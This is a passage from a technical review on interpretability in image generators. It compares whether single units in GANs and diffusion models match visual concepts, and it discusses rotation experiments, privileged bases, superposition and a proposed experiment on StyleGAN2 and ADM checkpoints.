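The two lowest-scoring rows for most datasets, GAN inversion and GAN encoder, come from attempts to use GAN features on photographs directly. For the inversion row, an encoder network predicts each photograph's latent code. The pixel classifiers take the generator's activations for the reconstructed image as input, but their labels come from the original photograph.

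A generator can't produce every possible image. If no latent code produces a particular bedroom, the best available code gives a different bedroom. A lamp may be missing from the reconstruction or 20 pixels further left, so the classifier learns to label a patch of wall as "lamp". This problem is smaller for faces because they all resemble each other.

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023), which also compares single units across networks, gives an idea of the size of the error on varied images. It inverted 5,000 ImageNet photographs with StyleGAN-XL, a later and larger GAN. The reconstructions had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 14.0 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about a fifth of the full brightness range. Guiding the search with units that matched between the GAN and several image classifiers raised the ratio to 15.4 decibels and lowered the error to about a sixth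 of the range.

On horses, Baranchuk and colleagues got an mIoU of 45.4% when they used StyleGAN2 activations to label generated images, and 17.7% when they used them on inverted photographs. On faces, the difference was only 5.3 points. The inversion scores thus mostly measure how well the encoder and generator reproduce a photograph.

The GAN encoder row uses the encoder's activations instead of the generator's, which avoids the reconstruction. These scored higher on all six test sets, including CelebA-19 (53.9% against 51.5%) and ADE-Bedroom-30 (15.7% against 11.1%). But the encoder is a different network, trained after the GAN to find latent codes, so its scores are weak evidence about the generator's units. *Suppress Content Shift* (2024) lists identical inversion and encoder figures for bedrooms and horses, down to the standard deviations, so they don't seem to be independent measurements.

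### Other tests on both kinds of generator

Li and colleagues also compared GANs with diffusion models as teachers. They trained a student network, a ResNet-50, to reproduce a generator's activations at several resolutions, then fine-tuned the student on annotated images. In the table below, all the generators are frozen and the students share the same architecture. Mask AP (average precision) measures how well a network finds and outlines individual objects.

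| Generator that supplies the activations | ADE20K, mIoU | COCO, mask AP |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 40.8% | 36.9 |
| ICGAN | 41.2% | 36.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 41.4% | 39.4 |
| ADM (diffusion) | 42.5% | 40.1 |

The diffusion models score higher, narrowly on ADE20K and more clearly on COCO. In a similar test on street scenes, with both generators trained on those scenes, the mask AP was 21.4 for StyleGAN2 and 22.9 for ADM. Again, the GANs supplied activations for generated images and the diffusion models for photographs, so the gap between generated images and photographs favours diffusion. The fine-tuning also makes the scores a rather indirect measure of what the generators' activations contain.

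Du and colleagues avoided photographs for part of their comparison and tested each generator on its own images. Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, asked whether GANs and diffusion models contain properties of a scene that no one taught them. These include surface normals (the direction each surface faces), depth, and albedo (the colour of a surface without shadows or highlights). They used LoRA, a way to adapt a network by adding a small correction to some of its weight matrices:

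o = W·a + W_u·W_l·a

Here a is the layer's input and W is its original weight matrix. W_u and W_l are narrow matrices that training adjusts while W stays fixed, and they add less than 0.6% to the number of parameters. After training, the network's usual output is, for example, a map of surface normals instead of a picture. Du and colleagues used existing models' estimates of these properties both as training targets and to score the results. The table gives some of the errors on generated images.

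| Generator | Training images | Surface normals, mean error | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | Bedrooms | 13.9° | 0.090 |
| StyleGAN-XL | Faces | 15.3° | 0.134 |
| Stable Diffusion, one step | Varied | 16.6° | 0.118 |
| StyleGAN-XL | ImageNet | 24.1° | 0.218 |

The best and worst results both come from GANs, so the type of model matters less here than what it learned to generate. The GAN trained on bedrooms did better than Stable Diffusion, but bedrooms are easier than arbitrary scenes. Du and colleagues attribute the ImageNet GAN's poor result to its unrealistic images. Among three face generators, and among three versions of Stable Diffusion, those that made better images also gave better maps. If this holds more widely, the diffusion model ADM may have outperformed StyleGAN2 in Baranchuk and colleagues' experiments partly because it generates better bedrooms, cats and horses.

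A LoRA correction changes the activations, so it is not strictly a probe. Its results also depend on the pretrained weights, because the same training failed on a Stable Diffusion network with random weights. Linear probes on single layers of Stable Diffusion did much worse than LoRA. With 4,000 labelled images, the mean error for surface normals was 28.5° with the probe and 20.3° with LoRA. With 16,000 images, the probe's error was still 28.2°. Du and colleagues conclude that the information is spread through the network. They don't report linear probes for the GANs, so these results don't establish whether GANs differ from diffusion models in this respect.

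GANs have one property that Du and colleagues had not seen in diffusion models. *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More* (Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem, 2023) showed that adding a fixed offset to the latent code w makes StyleGAN output a depth map instead of the image. Other offsets give surface normals, albedo, shading or a segmentation, and none of this requires changing the weights. The same offset works for different images, so the generator has a consistent direction in latent space for each property. But a shift in w generally changes the style parameters of many channels at once, so this isn't evidence that single channels carry the properties.

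### Matching single units across networks

Unlike these comparisons, *Rosetta Neurons* scores single units, and it does so without masks. It runs a GAN's images through an image classifier and correlates the activation maps of every GAN unit with those of every classifier unit, over all images and positions. Two units match if each is among the other's five most correlated units. For the GANs tested (BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL), this typically gave around 50 shared concepts per dataset, including object parts, colours and contours. The procedure failed on diffusion models.

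That failure no longer holds for diffusion models that generate an image in one step. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) matched feed-forward neurons of one-step diffusion transformers with neurons of image encoders such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2. They found many matches, and far fewer in untrained networks. A language model more often judged the matched neurons to have a single coherent meaning when the models were larger, but in the main experiment it rated the OpenCLIP neurons, not the diffusion neurons matched to them.

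The study includes no GAN, and its counts can't be meaningfully compared with the GAN counts in *Rosetta Neurons*. It uses 50,000 images instead of 1,600, and its matching rule is stricter because two neurons must be each other's single nearest match.

The same problem arises with the two most detailed sets of results on single units, the sofa and table channels in *GAN Dissection* and Shabalin and colleagues' interpretability scores for FLUX neurons. The GAN results depend on overlap with masks, and the FLUX scores depend on a language model's ratings. A neuron that responds to the edges of furry animals could get a high rating from the language model without matching any listed class, and a channel that barely passes the IoU threshold for sofas could get a low rating. The GANs also generate only one kind of scene, whereas FLUX generates almost anything, so a FLUX neuron has many more unrelated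 things to respond to.

### A test that could compare the units

The comparison could start from existing StyleGAN2 and ADM checkpoints trained on the same LSUN bedroom images. It would need only forward passes and small probes, with no new generator training.

1. Generate 10,000 bedrooms with StyleGAN2 and store the activations of its convolutional layers. Add noise to the same images, run them through the diffusion model and store its activations too. Both networks then have activations for the same pictures.
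2. Label all the images with one segmentation network, so that there is a single set of masks. Check its masks against the 40 GAN bedrooms that Baranchuk and colleagues' annotators labelled by hand.
3. Draw the same number of channels from each network, from layers with the same grid size. For each channel, choose a threshold on half the images and compute the IoU with every class on the other half. Compare the whole distribution of best IoUs, since a count above 0.04 or 0.05 hides how far above it the units lie.
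4. Scale every channel to the same variance, multiply the activations at each position by a random orthogonal matrix (a rotation), and compute the IoUs again.
5. Train a linear probe for each class that may use only k channels, with k = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all of them. Plot the mIoU against k for the original and the rotated activations.

Scaling the channels doesn't change the original IoUs, because the thresholds scale too. Without scaling, a few channels with very large values would dominate every rotated unit.

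Comparing equal numbers of channels matters because Dravid and colleagues found that the number of matched neurons grows with roughly the 0.5th to 0.7th power of the total. A network with ten times as many neurons would have only three to five times as many matches, so its share of matched neurons would be about a third to a half as large. If clean channels follow a similar rule, a large diffusion network would look less interpretable than a small GAN just because it is larger.

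The rotation is the baseline for unit alignment because it should hardly change the score of a probe that can use all the channels. If single channels carry the concepts, their IoUs should fall sharply after rotation, and the rotated probes should need more channels to reach the same mIoU. If the curves before and after rotation coincide, the network's own channels are no better than random directions.

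Suppose linear probes reach 45% on both models using every channel. If the GAN's probes reach 40% with four channels per class and the diffusion model's probes need 64 to do the same, the classes are equally decodable in both models but much closer to being aligned with individual channels in the GAN.

Picking the best of many noise levels for each channel would give the diffusion model more chances than the GAN to match a mask. It would be fairer to choose one level for the whole layer, using images that aren't in the test, and then report how many labels change at other levels. Testing on GAN images could also put the diffusion model at a disadvantage, since it learned from photographs. Repeating its half of the test on photographs and on its own images would show whether it does.

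Even a clear difference would at first apply only to these two checkpoints. StyleGAN2 and ADM differ in architecture as well as in training; for example, ADM has attention layers that StyleGAN2 lacks. To attribute the difference to the training objective, researchers would need to compare a GAN and a diffusion model with similar layers, each trained several times from different random starting weights.

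## Explanations for how concepts are spread over units

Nobody has yet measured whether individual units correspond to concepts more or less cleanly in diffusion models than in GANs, so any explanation of a difference is partly conjecture. The proposed mechanisms are easier to check, and researchers have tested several of them on image classifiers and very small networks. A few studies have examined the internals of diffusion models.

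### The rotation experiment

A layer of 256 units has infinitely many directions, and only 256 of them are unit axes. *Network Dissection* (Bau et al.) tested whether recognizable concepts line up with those axes more than with other directions. If concepts lie along most directions, a unit's label means little, because a random mixture of units would also get one. An earlier study had found no difference between the high-level units of classifiers and random combinations of them. If training instead lines up concepts with units, mixing the units should remove the labels.

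The test used the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, trained to classify scenes.

1. Draw a random 256 × 256 orthogonal matrix Q, with every rotation equally likely.
2. Replace the activations f(x) at each position by Q·f(x), so that each new unit is a weighted sum of the old ones.
3. Dissect the new units and count the concepts that match at least one of them.

The count fell by 80% under the full rotation. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, using fractional powers Q^α with α between 0 and 1, and the count fell as the rotation grew. Like the Hadamard mixing, the rotation loses no information, so a network that first undoes it gives exactly the original output. The labels therefore depend on the unit axes, and a network can be equally accurate whether or not its units have clear labels.

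### Why the unit axes can be special

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls unit axes a "privileged basis" when the architecture treats them differently from other directions. The usual cause is a nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately. ReLU, for example, turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the activations by 45°, (1, −1) becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The results differ, so the next layer can't simply undo a rotation that came before a ReLU. Without the ReLU it could, and the architecture would not favor any set of axes.

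*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes a later layer can undo. For ReLU, the only such changes are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. The same holds for leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them and is common in GAN generators.

They then repeated the rotation experiment on three classifiers. In an ordinary ResNet-50, a ReLU follows each residual block, and the share of interpretable units fell with rotation. In a ResNet-50 trained without that ReLU, rotation did not change the share. In ConvNeXt, which also has no nonlinearity at that point, the share rose. Before rotation, both networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable units than the ordinary ResNet-50.

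*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested the cause more directly in a small network trained on handwritten digits. It applied the nonlinearity along 48 chosen directions in a layer of 24 neurons, and after training the activations lined up with those directions instead of with the neurons.

A privileged basis makes unit-aligned concepts more likely, but it doesn't guarantee them. Bau and colleagues found that batch normalization clearly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, even though it rescales each channel separately, which should also favour the unit axes. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. They suspect that batch normalization lets a network rotate its axes more easily during training, but they didn't test this.

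Training the same network twice also doesn't give the same units. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found that rotating trained layers at random raised the error about as much as leaving them untrained, so the axes matter. But the neurons of networks trained from different starting weights aligned poorly with each other. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found some agreement, in that such networks match better along their unit axes than after a rotation. Both results can hold if some units recur and many don't. The number of detectors was more stable, since Bau and colleagues got similar counts from AlexNets trained from different starting weights.

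### Scaling channels according to the picture

GAN generators and diffusion networks both apply nonlinearities to single units, so a privileged basis alone doesn't predict a difference between them, but channel scaling might. StyleGAN2's style parameters scale each channel according to the picture's content. If one channel draws earrings, changing one parameter can add or remove them, whereas 100 parameters have to change together if the earrings are spread over 100 channels. Content scaling could therefore lead the network to represent concepts in single channels. This is a conjecture, but it fits the earlier result that attributes line up better with StyleGAN2's style parameters than with the entries of the latent code w.

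A diffusion U-Net uses the embedding of the noise level to scale and shift the activations in each residual block, as Fuest and colleagues describe. A class-conditional U-Net such as ADM adds the class to the same signal. Two bedroom images at the same noise level get the same scaling and shift, so this signal can't strengthen a sofa channel in one image and weaken it in the other. Stable Diffusion brings in the prompt through cross-attention, whose output can point in any direction, so it doesn't favour single channels.

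Content scaling isn't necessary for units to match concepts. Progressive GAN has the table and sofa units described earlier, even though its normalization divides all activations at a position by the same number and so treats every direction alike. At most, content scaling makes such units cleaner.

A diffusion network can also have selective channels without it. Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, trained a small U-Net to remove noise from ImageNet pictures of 64 × 64 pixels. It has ReLUs, no attention and no input for the noise level or the class. They averaged each of the 512 channels in the middle block over all positions and measured how sparse the resulting list a is with the participation ratio:

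PR = (Σ|a_i|)² / (d · Σ a_i²)

The ratio is 1 if all d channels are equally active and 1/d if only one is. In the middle block it was roughly 0.2 to 0.3, as if 100 to 150 channels were equally active and the rest inactive. A random rotation would raise it to about 0.64, because the rotated values would be approximately normally distributed. The sparsity therefore depends on the channel axes and not just on the set of activations, but measuring how much of it comes from the ReLU alone would require a comparison with an untrained network.

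The channels fall into two groups. Common channels respond to most images and probably encode brightness or overall structure. Selective channels respond to few images, and the four examples shown respond to dog faces, birds on branches, cylindrical objects that fill the frame, and rectangular lattices. This is good evidence that single channels in a diffusion U-Net can be selective, but because of the averaging we can't compute an IoU for a "dog face" channel.

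| Network | Nonlinearity on single units | What scales or shifts whole channels | Evidence on single units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | Leaky ReLU | Nothing that depends on the image | Many units match objects |
| StyleGAN2 | Leaky ReLU | Image content | 1,871 of 6,048 channels affect mainly one region |
| ADM | SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU | Noise level and class | No count |
| Stable Diffusion U-Net | SiLU | Noise level | No count |
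| Kadkhodaie and colleagues' U-Net | ReLU | Nothing | Selective channels, not compared with masks |
| FLUX, feed-forward neurons | GELU, another smooth relative of ReLU | Noise level and prompt | Some neurons highly interpretable |

### Where the nonlinearity sits

The table omits a difference that may matter more than the scaling. In Progressive GAN and StyleGAN2, a layer ends with the nonlinearity. In ADM and Stable Diffusion, each residual block adds its result to the activations that entered it, and no nonlinearity follows the sum. Baranchuk and colleagues took their activations from these block outputs. Among Godfrey and colleagues' classifiers, the ones with this arrangement were those whose unit axes were no better than rotated ones.

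This suggests that in U-Nets, channels may line up with concepts just after a SiLU inside a block but not at the block's output. If so, dissecting block outputs would make diffusion units look less aligned with concepts than GAN units for a reason unrelated to denoising. One of Godfrey and colleagues' results makes the alignment inside the block less certain. In the ResNet-50 without the final ReLU, rotation also raised the number of interpretable units in a convolutional layer inside a residual block, so the position of one nonlinearity may affect units elsewhere in the block.

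FLUX fits the conjecture only in part. Some of its feed-forward neurons, which come right after a nonlinearity, are highly interpretable. But no such nonlinearity acts on the main stream of activations, and its highest-variance dimensions still lie along unit axes. This alignment puzzled Shabalin and colleagues. It shows that the main stream's axes aren't arbitrary, even if these channels don't detect objects. FLUX's normalization layers could single out the axes because they scale and shift each channel separately, but nobody has tested this explanation.

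### Superposition

The superposition hypothesis explains mixed units by proposing that a network has more features to represent than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* shows that very small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by representing them as directions nearly at right angles. Whether a neuron carries one feature or several depends on the features' sparsity, or how rarely each is present.

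Two units can store three concepts with the activations (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), which are 120° apart. The readout for each concept is the dot product of the units' activations with that concept's vector, followed by a ReLU. If only the first concept is present, the dot products are 1, −½ and −½, and the ReLU makes the readout exactly right. If the first two are present together, their activations add and the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so each concept appears at half strength. Superposition therefore causes little error as long as concepts rarely occur together. This suits images well, because a position usually shows only one object.

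With a threshold of 0, dissection would find that the first unit in this layer is active only for the first concept and the second unit only for the second. Each unit would appear to represent a single concept. No unit would match the third concept, although a linear probe can detect it. Superposition can therefore cause dissection to miss concepts, as well as making units appear to represent several.

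A GAN trained on living rooms has to draw only a few dozen kinds of object and may have more channels than it needs, which would explain why 65 of 512 units in one layer match sofas. Stable Diffusion has 1,280 channels in its widest layers, but it was trained on a web-scale set of images that show almost anything, so it may have to use the same channel for several concepts. If this explanation is right, the breadth of the training data matters more than whether the model is a GAN or a diffusion model. A GAN trained on hundreds of scene types would also have units that mix concepts, and a diffusion model trained only on bedrooms would have units that each match one concept.

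The evidence is indirect. Liu and colleagues' GANs, trained on 365 scene types, have many units whose labels change with the condition, but the pictures change too. Bau and colleagues varied the number of units instead of the data. When they tripled the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet variant from 256 to 768 units, they found many more detectors at nearly the same accuracy, as one would expect if there had been too few units. But the number of unique concepts didn't rise much further with 1,024 and 2,048 units. Either the network can't separate more concepts, or no more are useful for classifying scenes.

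Kadkhodaie and colleagues' U-Net is evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which broad training data forces every unit to mix concepts. It was trained on all of ImageNet with only 512 channels in its middle block, yet some of its channels are selective. The common channels could well be mixtures, though.

### Neurons against dictionaries in human studies

If superposition is widespread, directions from a learned dictionary should make more sense to people than single neurons do. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, tested this with 481 participants and 80 neurons from each of two classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activate it most, factorized the layer's activations on those images into ten non-negative directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.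 These directions influenced the classifiers' decisions at least as much as the neurons did.

In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activate the neuron or direction, nine contrasting images, and two more images. They chose which of the last two shared a visual pattern with the strongly activating ones. In the first experiment, people could sometimes solve the task by recognizing a category, such as "not a monkey", without finding the pattern. The later experiments therefore took the contrasting images from the same or related ImageNet categories where possible.

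| Experiment | Network | Neurons | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, without the category control | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II, with the control | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III, with the control | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The dictionary directions scored higher than the neurons every time, and their scores rose with depth in both networks. The neurons also did fairly well, so these results don't show that single units are generally meaningless. ResNet50 and VGG16 are about equally interpretable when judged by their neurons, but ResNet50 is clearly more interpretable when judged by its dictionary directions. Counting clean units in a GAN and a diffusion model could mislead in the same way, by making the model with more spread-out concepts seem to have fewer concepts.

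Colin and colleagues also measured how closely each dictionary direction aligns with a single neuron. For a direction with p non-negative entries, the score is

(√p − L1/L2) / (√p − 1)

where L1 is the sum of the entries and L2 the square root of the sum of their squares. It is 1 if the direction uses one neuron and 0 if it uses all of them equally. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 512 neurons, a direction spread equally over about 195 neurons would score 0.40, and one spread over about 166 would score 0.45. Neither network is anywhere near one neuron per concept by this measure.

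They attribute ResNet50's lower score to greater superposition. This is plausible, but concepts may instead lie in directions rotated away from the unit axes, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) adds that mixing can also arise by accident. A dictionary can separate rotated concepts too, as in the Hadamard example, so its success doesn't show that the network had too few units. The participants also judged whole images, so a pattern they recognized may not match a mask.

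### Building a layout or recognizing one

A GAN generator must create an image's layout from a latent vector, whereas a diffusion U-Net usually receives a noisy image that already contains one. The U-Net has to recognize that layout, and its skip connections carry detail around the deepest layers. Object units might therefore be clear in the middle of a GAN, where the objects take shape, while the information in a U-Net might be more scattered. In a related point, Fuest and colleagues write that diffusion models, unlike GANs, have no fixed component that captures the representation of the data.

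Kadkhodaie and colleagues' measurements support part of this account. The activations became less sparse across the encoder blocks and sparser across the middle and decoder blocks. They interpret this to mean that the encoder extracts image structures, while the middle and decoder blocks suppress the channels that mainly carry noise. Each decoder block removes noise from the activations that arrive through its skip connection, using the already cleaned activations from the block below. In such a network, no single layer needs to encode the whole image, whereas each layer of a Progressive GAN does.

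The middle block holds more of the layout than this account suggests. Kadkhodaie and colleagues generated images from noise while repeatedly adjusting them until the block's 512 channel averages matched those of a chosen photograph. The images differed in detail but shared the photograph's overall arrangement. The averages can encode layout even though they are taken over all positions, because the zeros that convolutional layers add around the edges of an image let deep channels pick up position.

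The contrast also weakens at the start of generation, when the input is pure noise and a diffusion model must invent a layout as a GAN does. If having to invent a layout produces clean object units, they should appear at high noise levels and fade later. Tinaz and colleagues found that their sparse features became slightly more specific as the picture took shape. This weakly suggests the opposite, although these were learned features rather than channels.

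Another conjecture is that using one network for all noise levels makes single units respond to several concepts, because a channel may have to represent fine detail at low noise and layout at high noise. However, the vectors of channel averages in the middle block of Kadkhodaie and colleagues' network mostly kept their direction as the noise grew.

### Why denoising should produce semantic features

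Kadkhodaie and colleagues start from older denoisers, which converted the noisy image into a form where the true image occupied a few large values and the noise was spread over all the values. These denoisers then removed the small values and converted the result back. Suppose there are 100 values, each with noise of about 1. If a signal with a total energy of 100 is a single value of 10, removing everything below 3 keeps it. If the same energy is spread as 1 in each value, the same step removes nearly all of it. A good denoiser therefore needs patterns that can describe real images with only a few active at a time, and such patterns tend to be meaningful.

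If the ReLUs remove the noise, they do so one channel at a time, which would favour patterns that lie along channel axes. Denoising might then produce fairly clean units, contrary to the idea that diffusion models mix concepts more than GANs do. This last step is conjecture, but the sparse middle block is consistent with it.

The patterns that channels respond to, however, need not match the classes used in a dissection. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues clustered images by their channel averages, the clusters grouped dogs by pose rather than breed and cars by orientation rather than make. A channel that responds consistently to "animal facing left on grass" could still have a low IoU with every object class.

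*Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why activations are often most useful at intermediate noise levels. It assumes that each class of images occupies its own small set of directions, and that every image also has a weaker component, of relative size δ, in the directions of other classes. When the class is clear, the best denoiser multiplies the class component by 1/(1 + σ²) and the weaker component by δ²/(δ² + σ²), where σ is the size of the added noise. With δ = 0.2, these factors are 0.99 and 0.80 at σ = 0.1, but 0.50 and 0.04 at σ = 1. More noise removes irrelevant detail faster than class information, until the denoiser can no longer tell the classes apart.

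The performance of linear probes on real diffusion models also peaked at intermediate noise. When a model trained on few images began to memorize them, the peak disappeared and performance only fell as noise increased. *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles* (2026) similarly describes a "semantic window" at intermediate noise, where activations depend least on incidental details and work best for other tasks.

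None of this predicts that concepts will align with individual units. In Li and colleagues' model, each class has its own group of units by design, and rotating the units within a group doesn't change the output. The theory explains why a class can be decoded, but not why a single unit would represent a particular part of it.

*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) predicts how single units respond to memorized and newly generated images, and tests the prediction on several models, including Stable Diffusion v1.4. Memorized images produce high activations in a few neurons, while newly generated images produce more balanced activations. A very strong response in one unit may therefore indicate a memorized image rather than a clean concept. Balanced activations don't necessarily mean that each unit mixes several patterns, since 100 active channels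 can each represent a different one.

### Which explanations the evidence can separate

Object units do not require content scaling, since Progressive GAN has them without it. Recognizable concepts also do not lie equally along every direction, at least in layers that end with a ReLU. The nonlinearity is the explanation with the best causal support, because changing it also changed how concepts aligned with units. All of that support comes from classifiers and small networks.

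Superposition and a rotation of the axes remain hard to tell apart, because both produce mixed units that a dictionary can separate. Training two U-Nets of the same design, one on bedrooms and one on ImageNet, would help distinguish them. If superposition is responsible, the bedroom model should have less mixed channels. If the axes are rotated because no nonlinearity follows the residual sum, both models should have poorly aligned channels at their block outputs and better aligned ones just after a SiLU. Existing ADM checkpoints could be used to compare block outputs with SiLU outputs, without new training.

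The layout explanation is the hardest to isolate because GANs and U-Nets differ in many other ways. Training a diffusion network without skip connections would at least show whether those connections cause concepts to be spread over units.
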